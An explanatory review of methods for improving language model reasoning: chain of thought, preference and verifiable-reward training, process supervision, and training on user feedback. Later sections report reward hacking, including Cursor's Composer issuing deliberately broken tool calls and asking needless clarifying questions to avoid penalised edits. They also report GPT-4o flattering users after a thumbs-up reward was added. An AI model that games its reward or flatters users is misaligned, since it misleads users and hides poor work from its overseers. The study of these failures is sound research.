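# User Feedback, Tools, Self-Reflection and Guiding Principles as Ways to Improve Language Model Reasoning

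## How language models reason, and four ways to improve it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a problem with several steps immediately or write out its reasoning first. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and much of the work on improving how models reason aims to make it correct. User feedback, tools such as a code interpreter, the model's review of its own output, and written principles can all help. Developers use all four, sometimes during training and sometimes while the model is answering.

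### Chain of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt for the model to imitate. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried. The improvement seems to come from the steps themselves, since replacing them with a row of dots or putting them after the answer gave about the same results as no working at all.

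Take a slightly harder problem. A bag holds three red balls and two blue ones, and someone draws two without putting the first back. What is the probability that the two differ in colour? Suppose a model writes this:

1. The probability that the first ball is red is 3/5.
2. Four balls remain, two of them blue, so the probability that the second is blue is 2/4.
3. The probability of one ball of each colour is therefore 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.
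4. The answer is 3/10.

Step 3 is wrong because it leaves out the draws in which the blue ball comes first. These add another 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10, so the correct answer is 3/5. Small, isolated mistakes like this are common. Wei and colleagues read 50 reasoning chains that had led one model to wrong answers and judged 46% of them almost correct, with errors such as a slip in calculation or a single missing step.

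### Changing the model or changing the answer

A developer can act on such a mistake in post-training or at inference time, while the model is answering. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference-time methods change how the model produces an answer without changing its weights. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, draw the same line between optimising a model and refining its output. The difference matters for safety as well as cost, because a bad correction in post-training affects every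 later user instead of a single answer.

The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes a good solution to the ball problem, and training raises the probability of every token in it, weighting each token equally. This gives the model good examples but no information about its own mistakes.

Preference pairs bring the mistakes in. A pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a mark on the better one: here, a solution that reaches 3/5 and the one above that reaches 3/10. Developers long used such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers roughly as people would, and then trained the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate network. Their method, DPO, needs only the pairs and a frozen copy of the model from before this training,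 the reference model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss, which training tries to make small, is:

loss = −log σ( β · log(p(w)/q(w)) − β · log(p(l)/q(l)) )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, q is the probability that the reference model gives it, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. The loss falls as the ratio p/q for the preferred answer, w, rises relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer, l. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss drops to about 0.63. The largest updates come from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

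The formula does not single out step 3, because the pair ranks two whole answers. The ranking is only as good as the judgement of whoever made it.

### Verifiable rewards

In mathematics and programming, software can often check a model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes post-training for open models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model. The function may compare a final answer with the known one or run a program against tests.

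Many systems turn these checks into training updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of answers to one problem, and each answer receives an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

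Suppose the model answers the ball problem eight times, and two answers reach 3/5. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the group size, eight, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. A single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65. Problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always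 fails therefore carry extra weight, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as a bias of the method.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied this recipe to a pre-trained model, sampling 16 answers per question and rewarding only correct results and proper formatting. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the designers intended.

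A checker of final answers also can't tell sound steps from faulty ones. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training makes the sound steps 1 and 2 in the six wrong solutions less likely, along with the faulty step 3. One of the two solutions marked correct might have said only that three of the five balls are red, so the answer is 3/5. That reasoning is worthless, but it still receives the full advantage of +1.73.

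### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single sampled answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves the ball problem a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, since 1 − (3/4)⁸ is about 0.90. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate pass@k, which is to draw more than k samples and calculate what fraction of the possible groups of k contain a correct one. Their code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. As they point out, pass@k is the score a model would get if an all-knowing judge picked from its k answers. It measures how often the model can produce a correct answer within k attempts, but a user without such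 a judge can't reliably pick that answer out.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions, which has led to a long argument over what training with verifiable rewards does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better at k = 1, but as k grew the untrained ones caught up and overtook them. The untrained version of one 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at k = 128 on the Minerva benchmark. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, since Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely solved and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. They concluded that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but teaches it no new kinds of reasoning.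 *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, which gained 2.1 points at pass@1 but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at pass@64.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, though it can still narrow the range of answers the model produces. Most updates in ordinary training go to such problems. In their run, going from 5 to 20 passes over the training data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above that of the untrained model. Ordinary training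 also made some problems solvable that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts.

That is good evidence that the ceiling can move, although it comes from 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set. It also fits the finding in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that the losses occur on problems the original model rarely solves. Either way, a verifiable reward adds little outside information. It only indicates whether an answer is correct, so the model has to find the solution itself.

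### Judging the result or judging the steps

Everything from the preference pair onwards has been outcome supervision, which judges only the final result. Process supervision judges the steps that lead to it. For the ball problem, it would mark steps 1 and 2 as right and step 3 as wrong, and it would reject the solution that reached 3/5 by counting red balls.

The best-known experiment with it is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and paid labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. In most of the work, they stopped at the first wrong step. They mainly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. OpenAI released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

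The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates into one score. If it gave the four steps above 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.90, the whole solution would score under 0.09. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from many samples gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, which may explain some of the gap, but the process reward model also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found that the two kinds of supervision worked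 about equally well on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the studies to the amount of step-level labelling.

They also argued that process supervision is safer, since it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, and that here the safer method also performed better. The experiment supports this less firmly than it may seem to, because they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and never trained the solution-writing model against it. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how models trained directly on step scores can exploit quirks in the scoring model without reasoning any better. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds that step-level reward models are often better at selecting answers, but that their advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning,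 where outcome rewards sometimes beat them.

### Four ways to repair step 3

If a user replies to the earlier wrong solution with "Step 3 looks wrong," the model then has a possible location for the error but no correction, and the user may not know the right answer either. The user decides what counts as an error, which works here because the user is right. The same remark about a correct step would put just as much pressure on the model to change it, and giving in would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. A developer can also turn the exchange into a preference pair, with the revised solution marked as better, and training on that pair lets the user's opinion influence the model's weights.

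A code interpreter lets the model check its answer by running a program. A short program can list all 20 ordered draws, count the 12 with two colours and return 0.6. This shows that 3/10 is wrong, but not where the solution failed. The model still has to choose the right calculation, because a program that counts only red-then-blue draws will return 0.3 and seem to confirm the mistake. When the program is correct, the benefit goes beyond more accurate arithmetic, since researchers have proved that tools extend what a model can do.

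When a model only rereads its work, it gets no new information and judges each step with the same weights that produced it. Rereading can still help, because a missing case may be easier to notice in a finished solution than to avoid while writing one. DeepSeek's model began to recheck its own work during training, although nobody had taught it to. Rechecking improves accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils.

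The last kind of help is a written rule, such as "List the cases before multiplying." Its author wrote it for a whole class of problems without knowing about this bag of balls, but it applies here. A model that has written down both "red then blue" and "blue then red" is unlikely to make the omission in step 3. The author decides what good working looks like, while the model decides whether the rule applies and how to follow it. A model could list one case, treat the rule as satisfied and go on to answer 3/10. In training, a developer can give a grader the same rule as the standard for comparing answers, and the results then depend heavily on how the grader interprets it.

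Real systems mix these sources, but we can tell them apart by asking where the information that corrects an error comes from, and whether the method makes the model easier or harder for people to align and supervise. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on a model's behaviour, while granting that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open problem. People who oversee a model rely on the chain of thought to understand what it is doing. A method can raise the share of right answers and still make the chain of thought a less reliable guide, for instance by rewarding working that looks careful whether or not the answer depends on it.

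## Training on the corrections users make in conversation

People often correct chat assistants by pointing out a mistake, asking for a shorter answer or repeating an instruction that the model ignored. Developers can collect huge numbers of these messages at little cost, and the messages come from people who wanted the answer for their own purposes. But a correction usually doesn't include the right answer, so developers need a way to turn it into a training signal.

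### Rewriting answers from user feedback

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, first used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% | "how begin conversation with girl that i like" |
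| New request | 40.40% | "teach me speak english" |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | "i said 2000 + word" |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | "give me 20 more" |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages, but the category is loose. In one published example, a user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then how its social classes see the habit, which is more a follow-up question than a complaint. Praise is rare because satisfied users often leave, and it can mislead. Under the scoring prompts in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), thanks for the effort is not a clear verdict on the result.

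Meta's method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), uses the re-attempts with feedback. The model receives its earlier answer and the user's message and revises the answer. The model is prompted to keep the revision about the same length unless the user wants more, to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. The revision and the original then form a preference pair for DPO, with the revision marked as better. Each pair also includes a "persona", a list of up to five of the user's preferences about answers, which a model infers from the user's earlier conversations.

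Before training, a separate reward model scores both answers, and the researchers discard any pair in which the revision scores lower than the original. They also drop pairs in which the original is short or scores very badly, or in which the two scores differ widely, since these tend to come from unclear prompts. The user's message guides the revision, but most of the benefit of training depends on this filtering. On an evaluation built from held-out WildChat conversations, training gained 2.5 points without the filter and 23.4 points with it. On standard instruction-following benchmarks, the gains were 3.3 and 17.7 points.

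To measure how much the user's message itself contributes, Jin and colleagues ran the same procedure but had the model write its second answer from scratch, without seeing the first answer or the user's reply. OpenAI's o3 then compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they started from, won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on rewrites from scratch raised this to 46.3%, and training on user-guided rewrites raised it to 52.0%, so 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained came without any user correction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of instruction following, the two kinds of training scored almost the same after adjusting for response length, with 34.7% for rewrites from scratch and 35.2% for user-guided rewrites.

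The experiment may understate what users contribute. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its replies in the logs with replies from Llama. The users had been reacting to ChatGPT, so some of their complaints may not have applied to the answers Llama was asked to revise.

### Better reasoning, with simulated users

The researchers found no open dataset of real users correcting a model on complex reasoning problems, so they simulated the corrections. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K and used its step labels to write a user message for each one, pointing to the first wrong step, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The simulated user never gave the correct answer or explained the mistake. The model revised the solution, and the researchers then trained as before but without personas.

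Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the score rose from 26.3% to 33.1% even though all the training conversations were about mathematics.

This is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence about corrections from users. PRM800K's paid labellers knew what they were looking for and had worked through the solutions step by step. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a problem often can't find the first wrong step. The results table compares the trained model only with the model before training and omits rewrites from scratch, which had produced most of the gain in the WildChat evaluation and might have done so here too. The rejected solutions also came from the GPT-4-based model behind PRM800K rather than from Llama, so the two answers in a pair could differ in style as well as correctness,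 and DPO learns from any consistent difference.

### Scoring an answer again with hindsight

A preference pair ranks whole answers, so it doesn't show which words the user objected to. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) proposed self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. The method gives every token its own advantage and needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model.

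The model first answers as usual, and the user replies. The same model then goes back over the answer it has already given and computes how probable each token would have been if the prompt had included the user's reply. An added line in the prompt introduces the reply as a future message and tells the model to use it as guidance. The advantage of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

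advantage = log( p(token | conversation, user's reply, earlier tokens) / p(token | conversation, earlier tokens) )

A token gets a positive advantage if it becomes more probable in hindsight and a negative one if it becomes less probable. Training then makes tokens with a negative advantage less likely in similar conversations.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer "YES or NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation could go like this:

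| Token | Before the reply | With the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The comma, where the model continued instead of stopping, gets nearly all the penalty. The later words get little or none because "water is wet" is a natural way to continue after the comma. Training lowers the probability of a comma after "YES", which leaves more probability for ending the answer there. GRPO would have given all six tokens the same advantage.

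Kleine Buening and colleagues also interpret the method theoretically as maximising the user's unstated reward. This interpretation assumes that users choose their replies according to how rewarding they are and that the model updates on a reply by Bayes' rule. The researchers call these assumptions idealised, and complaints fit them badly. By Bayes' rule, someone who reads "I said YES or NO only" should infer that the answer was probably too long, and so raise the probability of "YES, water is wet." The method instead lowers it, because its prompt tells the model to treat the message as guidance. The quality of the signal therefore depends on how well the model understands what the user wants.

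For training, they used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for correction. As a check, they repeated one model's training with the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
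| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard maths and coding prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The clearest gains are in following instructions and producing answers a judge prefers. On hard maths and coding prompts, the smaller model lost 1.2 points and the larger one gained 1.5, but with random conversations the larger one lost 0.6. The researchers suggest that smaller models are worse at interpreting a user's reply. Imitating ChatGPT does not explain the gains, since ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

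Irrelevant replies have little effect on training with this method. When a user responds to a draft email by asking for 27 × 4, the advantages stay close to zero. The method has no such protection against replies that are relevant but harmful. In one experiment, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers and then, after 250 interactions, switched to the opposite taste. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. Adapting this quickly is useful for personalisation, but a user who rewards evasive or misleading answers could steer the model just as quickly, and one who rewards agreement could teach it sycophancy. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and they suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets what users say.

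### How well models use good feedback

Rewriting and hindsight scoring both assume that a model can act on a correction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested this with feedback that few users could provide. One model tried to solve a problem. If it failed, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and in some tasks a full solution, explained what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, with up to ten rounds of feedback.

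Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated the accuracy a model would reach on each task if it used all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15–25% below this estimate on the 2024 AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. In a model-based classification of the remaining errors made by two versions of Claude 3.7, between 63% and 100%, depending on the task, were failures to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figure, for the AIME, covers only a handful of problems, since the competition has 30 in all.

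On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two choices, even though they could eventually have found the right option by eliminating each one they had learned was wrong. When the researchers sampled 25 new answers and removed those that had already failed, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target. They found no link between getting stuck and the model's confidence in its first answer, or how familiar the subject was likely to be from pre-training. Different models got stuck on different questions.

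Detailed feedback still helped much more than simply marking an answer wrong. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may use feedback better. The experiment also favored the models by asking for a new attempt only when an answer was wrong. Real users sometimes object to correct answers, but in this setup bad advice could never make a model abandon one.

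### When a model writes the feedback

Experiments that replace the user with another model, but still check the answers automatically, have produced larger gains in reasoning. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B criticise the attempts of Llama-3.1-8B, a model about thirty times smaller. The smaller model then revised its answer. It had no critic at test time, so the training had to improve its first attempt.

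One of Song and colleagues' two methods trains the model to produce its revised answers directly from the original question, using the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline. Suppose that two of eight first attempts at the ball problem are right and that the critic's comments lead to correct revisions of the other six. Each correct revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. If the baseline were the average reward of the revisions, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. The other method trains the model to predict the critic's comments, so it can learn even from attempts that fail.

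On Knights and Knaves, a family of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, GRPO alone reached 37.3% accuracy, training on revisions reached 80.2%, and training on predicted comments reached 88.0%. The benefit was much smaller on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where the corresponding figures with one training set were 52.6%, 54.8% and 56.7%. Training on revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced the comments with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Some of the gain may be knowledge passing from a large model to a small one.

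*MulFeRL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses the critic only when all eight sampled answers to a problem are wrong, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. It asks the critic, GPT-4o, to describe the main error and suggest a fix, inserts this text into the model's reasoning and samples eight new answers. If some are right, it applies ordinary GRPO. If all are right, it contrasts them with the eight earlier failures, using a loss similar to DPO's. If all are still wrong, it tries one more round of feedback, and if that also fails, it skips the update. The model learns only when the automatic check confirms an improvement, so the critic's opinion never serves as a reward.

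After this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks, compared with 50.3% before training and 61.2% after GRPO. Song and colleagues' method of predicting comments reached 62.8% in the same comparison. A form of SDPO reached 61.5%, barely more than GRPO, even though GPT-4o supplied its feedback.

Li and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the critic with an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B, and the average was still 65.6%. That keeps 4.4 of the 7.1 points gained over GRPO. Because this critic was the same model that training started from, the new information came from the answer checker. Extra attempts probably account for part of the gain as well. Removing the feedback rounds cut another model's AIME score from 24% to 16%, but this also removed the extra attempts, so it doesn't show how much the comments contributed.

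### What real users contribute

Programmers give richer feedback than most chat users because they often fix the model's output themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at the Chinese company Tencent on the code that developers eventually left where the model had made a suggestion. Another model cut this code down to the piece the developer needed at the time of the suggestion, and further checks removed errors and leaked passwords. With 50,000 such examples and five months of work on the pipeline, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company.

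Here the user supplies the correct answer as well as the objection, and the gain appears in daily work. But whether a developer accepts a suggestion depends on more than whether the code is correct. The pipeline also trained the model to make suggestions that a person could check in seconds and to offer none when none was needed. Either change could raise acceptance without improving the model's reasoning. Dong and colleagues also warn that a developer's final code may be a temporary compromise.

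Corrections in ordinary conversation are much less complete. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the lead author of *MulFeRL*, splits each user message into separate points and classifies them by what they imply for the original task. A point is a fix if every valid answer would have to satisfy it, like a factual correction. It is a refinement if it expresses a preference among valid answers, such as a request for a cooking analogy. It is neither if it is unrelated, contradictory or too vague to act on. In feedback from real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the points as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as neither.

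This changes what a model should learn from a correction. If one user wants a cooking analogy, the original SDPO may make such analogies more likely for everyone who asks a similar question. The new system, SLIFT, applies hindsight scoring only to the fixes. A second component learns from the refinements and decides whether to suggest a change to each new answer. In tests on Ministral3-14B, training on fixes and refinements in the same way lowered instruction-following scores. A frozen copy of the model labels which objections count as requirements, which gives the model considerable power over its own supervision, though a developer can read and check those labels.

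The same study shows why results from simulated users may not carry over to real ones. A separate model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. Feedback from simulated users met all four conditions on 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. When the researchers matched the kinds of task, the gap barely narrowed, to 96.7% versus 54.0%. After training on the real feedback, Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but lost 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. The refinement component did not intervene on any of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions.

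A poor signal is only one possible reason. Li and colleagues point out that the real conversations contained little of the knowledge-heavy reasoning that MMLU-Pro tests, so users had few chances to correct it. Users may also notice things that models miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes this case by comparing revisions based on a user's specific feedback with revisions based only on the conversation. However, one of its measures is whether the new answer resolves the user's complaint, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the complaint.

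Very little of the evidence for better reasoning comes from real users. Meta's gain of 5.3 points relied on errors that paid labellers had located, while the larger gains in *MulFeRL* and on logic puzzles relied on model critics and automatic checks. Using SDPO and SLIFT to train models on real conversations changed MMLU-Pro scores by −0.1 to +0.8 points. This training did make models better at following instructions and matching people's preferences, which users can judge without knowing the answer.

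## Rewarding a model for pleasing live users

To train on a correction, a developer has to work out what the user meant. A company can skip that step and reward the model for the user's reaction, such as giving a thumbs-up or keeping the code it wrote. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have both done this in products people use every day. Most of what we know about the training comes from the companies' own accounts.

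### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, ChatGPT ran on the model GPT-4o and had about 500 million users a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updated the model by fine-tuning it on good answers and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals scored answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The weight on each signal shaped how the model behaved.

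The update of 25 April 2025 combined several changes that had looked useful when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Others concerned the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

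OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reaction. That reaction was weak evidence because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-up clicks would tend to do well on them.

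The rollout took two days and ended on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI was concerned enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

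In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in the Khaleej Times, employees describe a candidate version called HH that users preferred and were more likely to return to daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and to keep them talking, and three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. This account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, managers approved the release to prioritise engagement, and the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

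Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an experiment that removes the thumbs reward and keeps the other changes. The company's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the damage the thumbs reward caused.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains it on users' reactions as they work. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which reproduce the computer well but do a poor job of simulating the person supervising the model. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

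Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs the new version through its test suites. If it finds no serious regression, it releases the new version and starts again. The process takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the model that Cursor is about to update. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

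In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error, so the size of these gains is hard to judge.

Training also produced two cases of reward hacking. The first arose because Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. A broken call therefore avoided a negative reward on tasks the model was likely to fail, and training made deliberately broken calls more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

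The second was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward function, though it doesn't say exactly how.

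Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect, because users who need to get something done will object, making each hack a bug report. This is true of hacks that get in the user's way, but it was Cursor's monitoring that caught the needless questions, and OpenAI's flattering model passed its A/B test because users liked the flattery. Cursor has a more reliable signal than a thumbs-up, since a programmer who keeps an edit has usually had some chance to see whether it works. However, Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour, which favours faults that take longer to appear, and some users can't see the outcome at all.

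Meta has been more cautious with reactions of this kind. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether users of Meta's social chat characters would give a thumbs-up, carry on talking or react in other ways. The data remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They used two of these predictions to select training examples, but relied on rankings by trained annotators for the main reward. They describe using such user signals well in reinforcement learning as an open problem. The annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, so the main reward still favoured pleasing users.

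### When approval and correctness come apart

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model. If training maximises the reward while keeping the model close to where it started, the ideal result is:

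new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × reward)

The constant s sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. An answer's probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its reward, and rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a user asks about the bag of three red and two blue balls and adds, "I think it's 3/10." The starting model agrees 20% of the time and gives the right answer, 3/5, the other 80%. The main reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for agreeing. A second reward predicts thumbs-up clicks. Because people like to hear that they are right, it gives 0.8 for agreeing and only 0.2 for correcting them. With these invented numbers, the outcome depends on how much weight the developer puts on approval:

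| Weight on approval | Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing | Agrees after training (s = 5) | Agrees after training (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 50.3% | 80.4% |

With equal weights, training reduces agreement with the mistake from 20% to 8.4%, compared with 0.2% under the main reward alone. A company that made this change would find its new release more sycophantic than the last one, even though the right answer still gets a higher reward. That would fit OpenAI's description of a primary reward that lost influence. Once the weight passes 0.625, agreeing gets a higher reward than correcting, and harder training makes the sycophancy worse.

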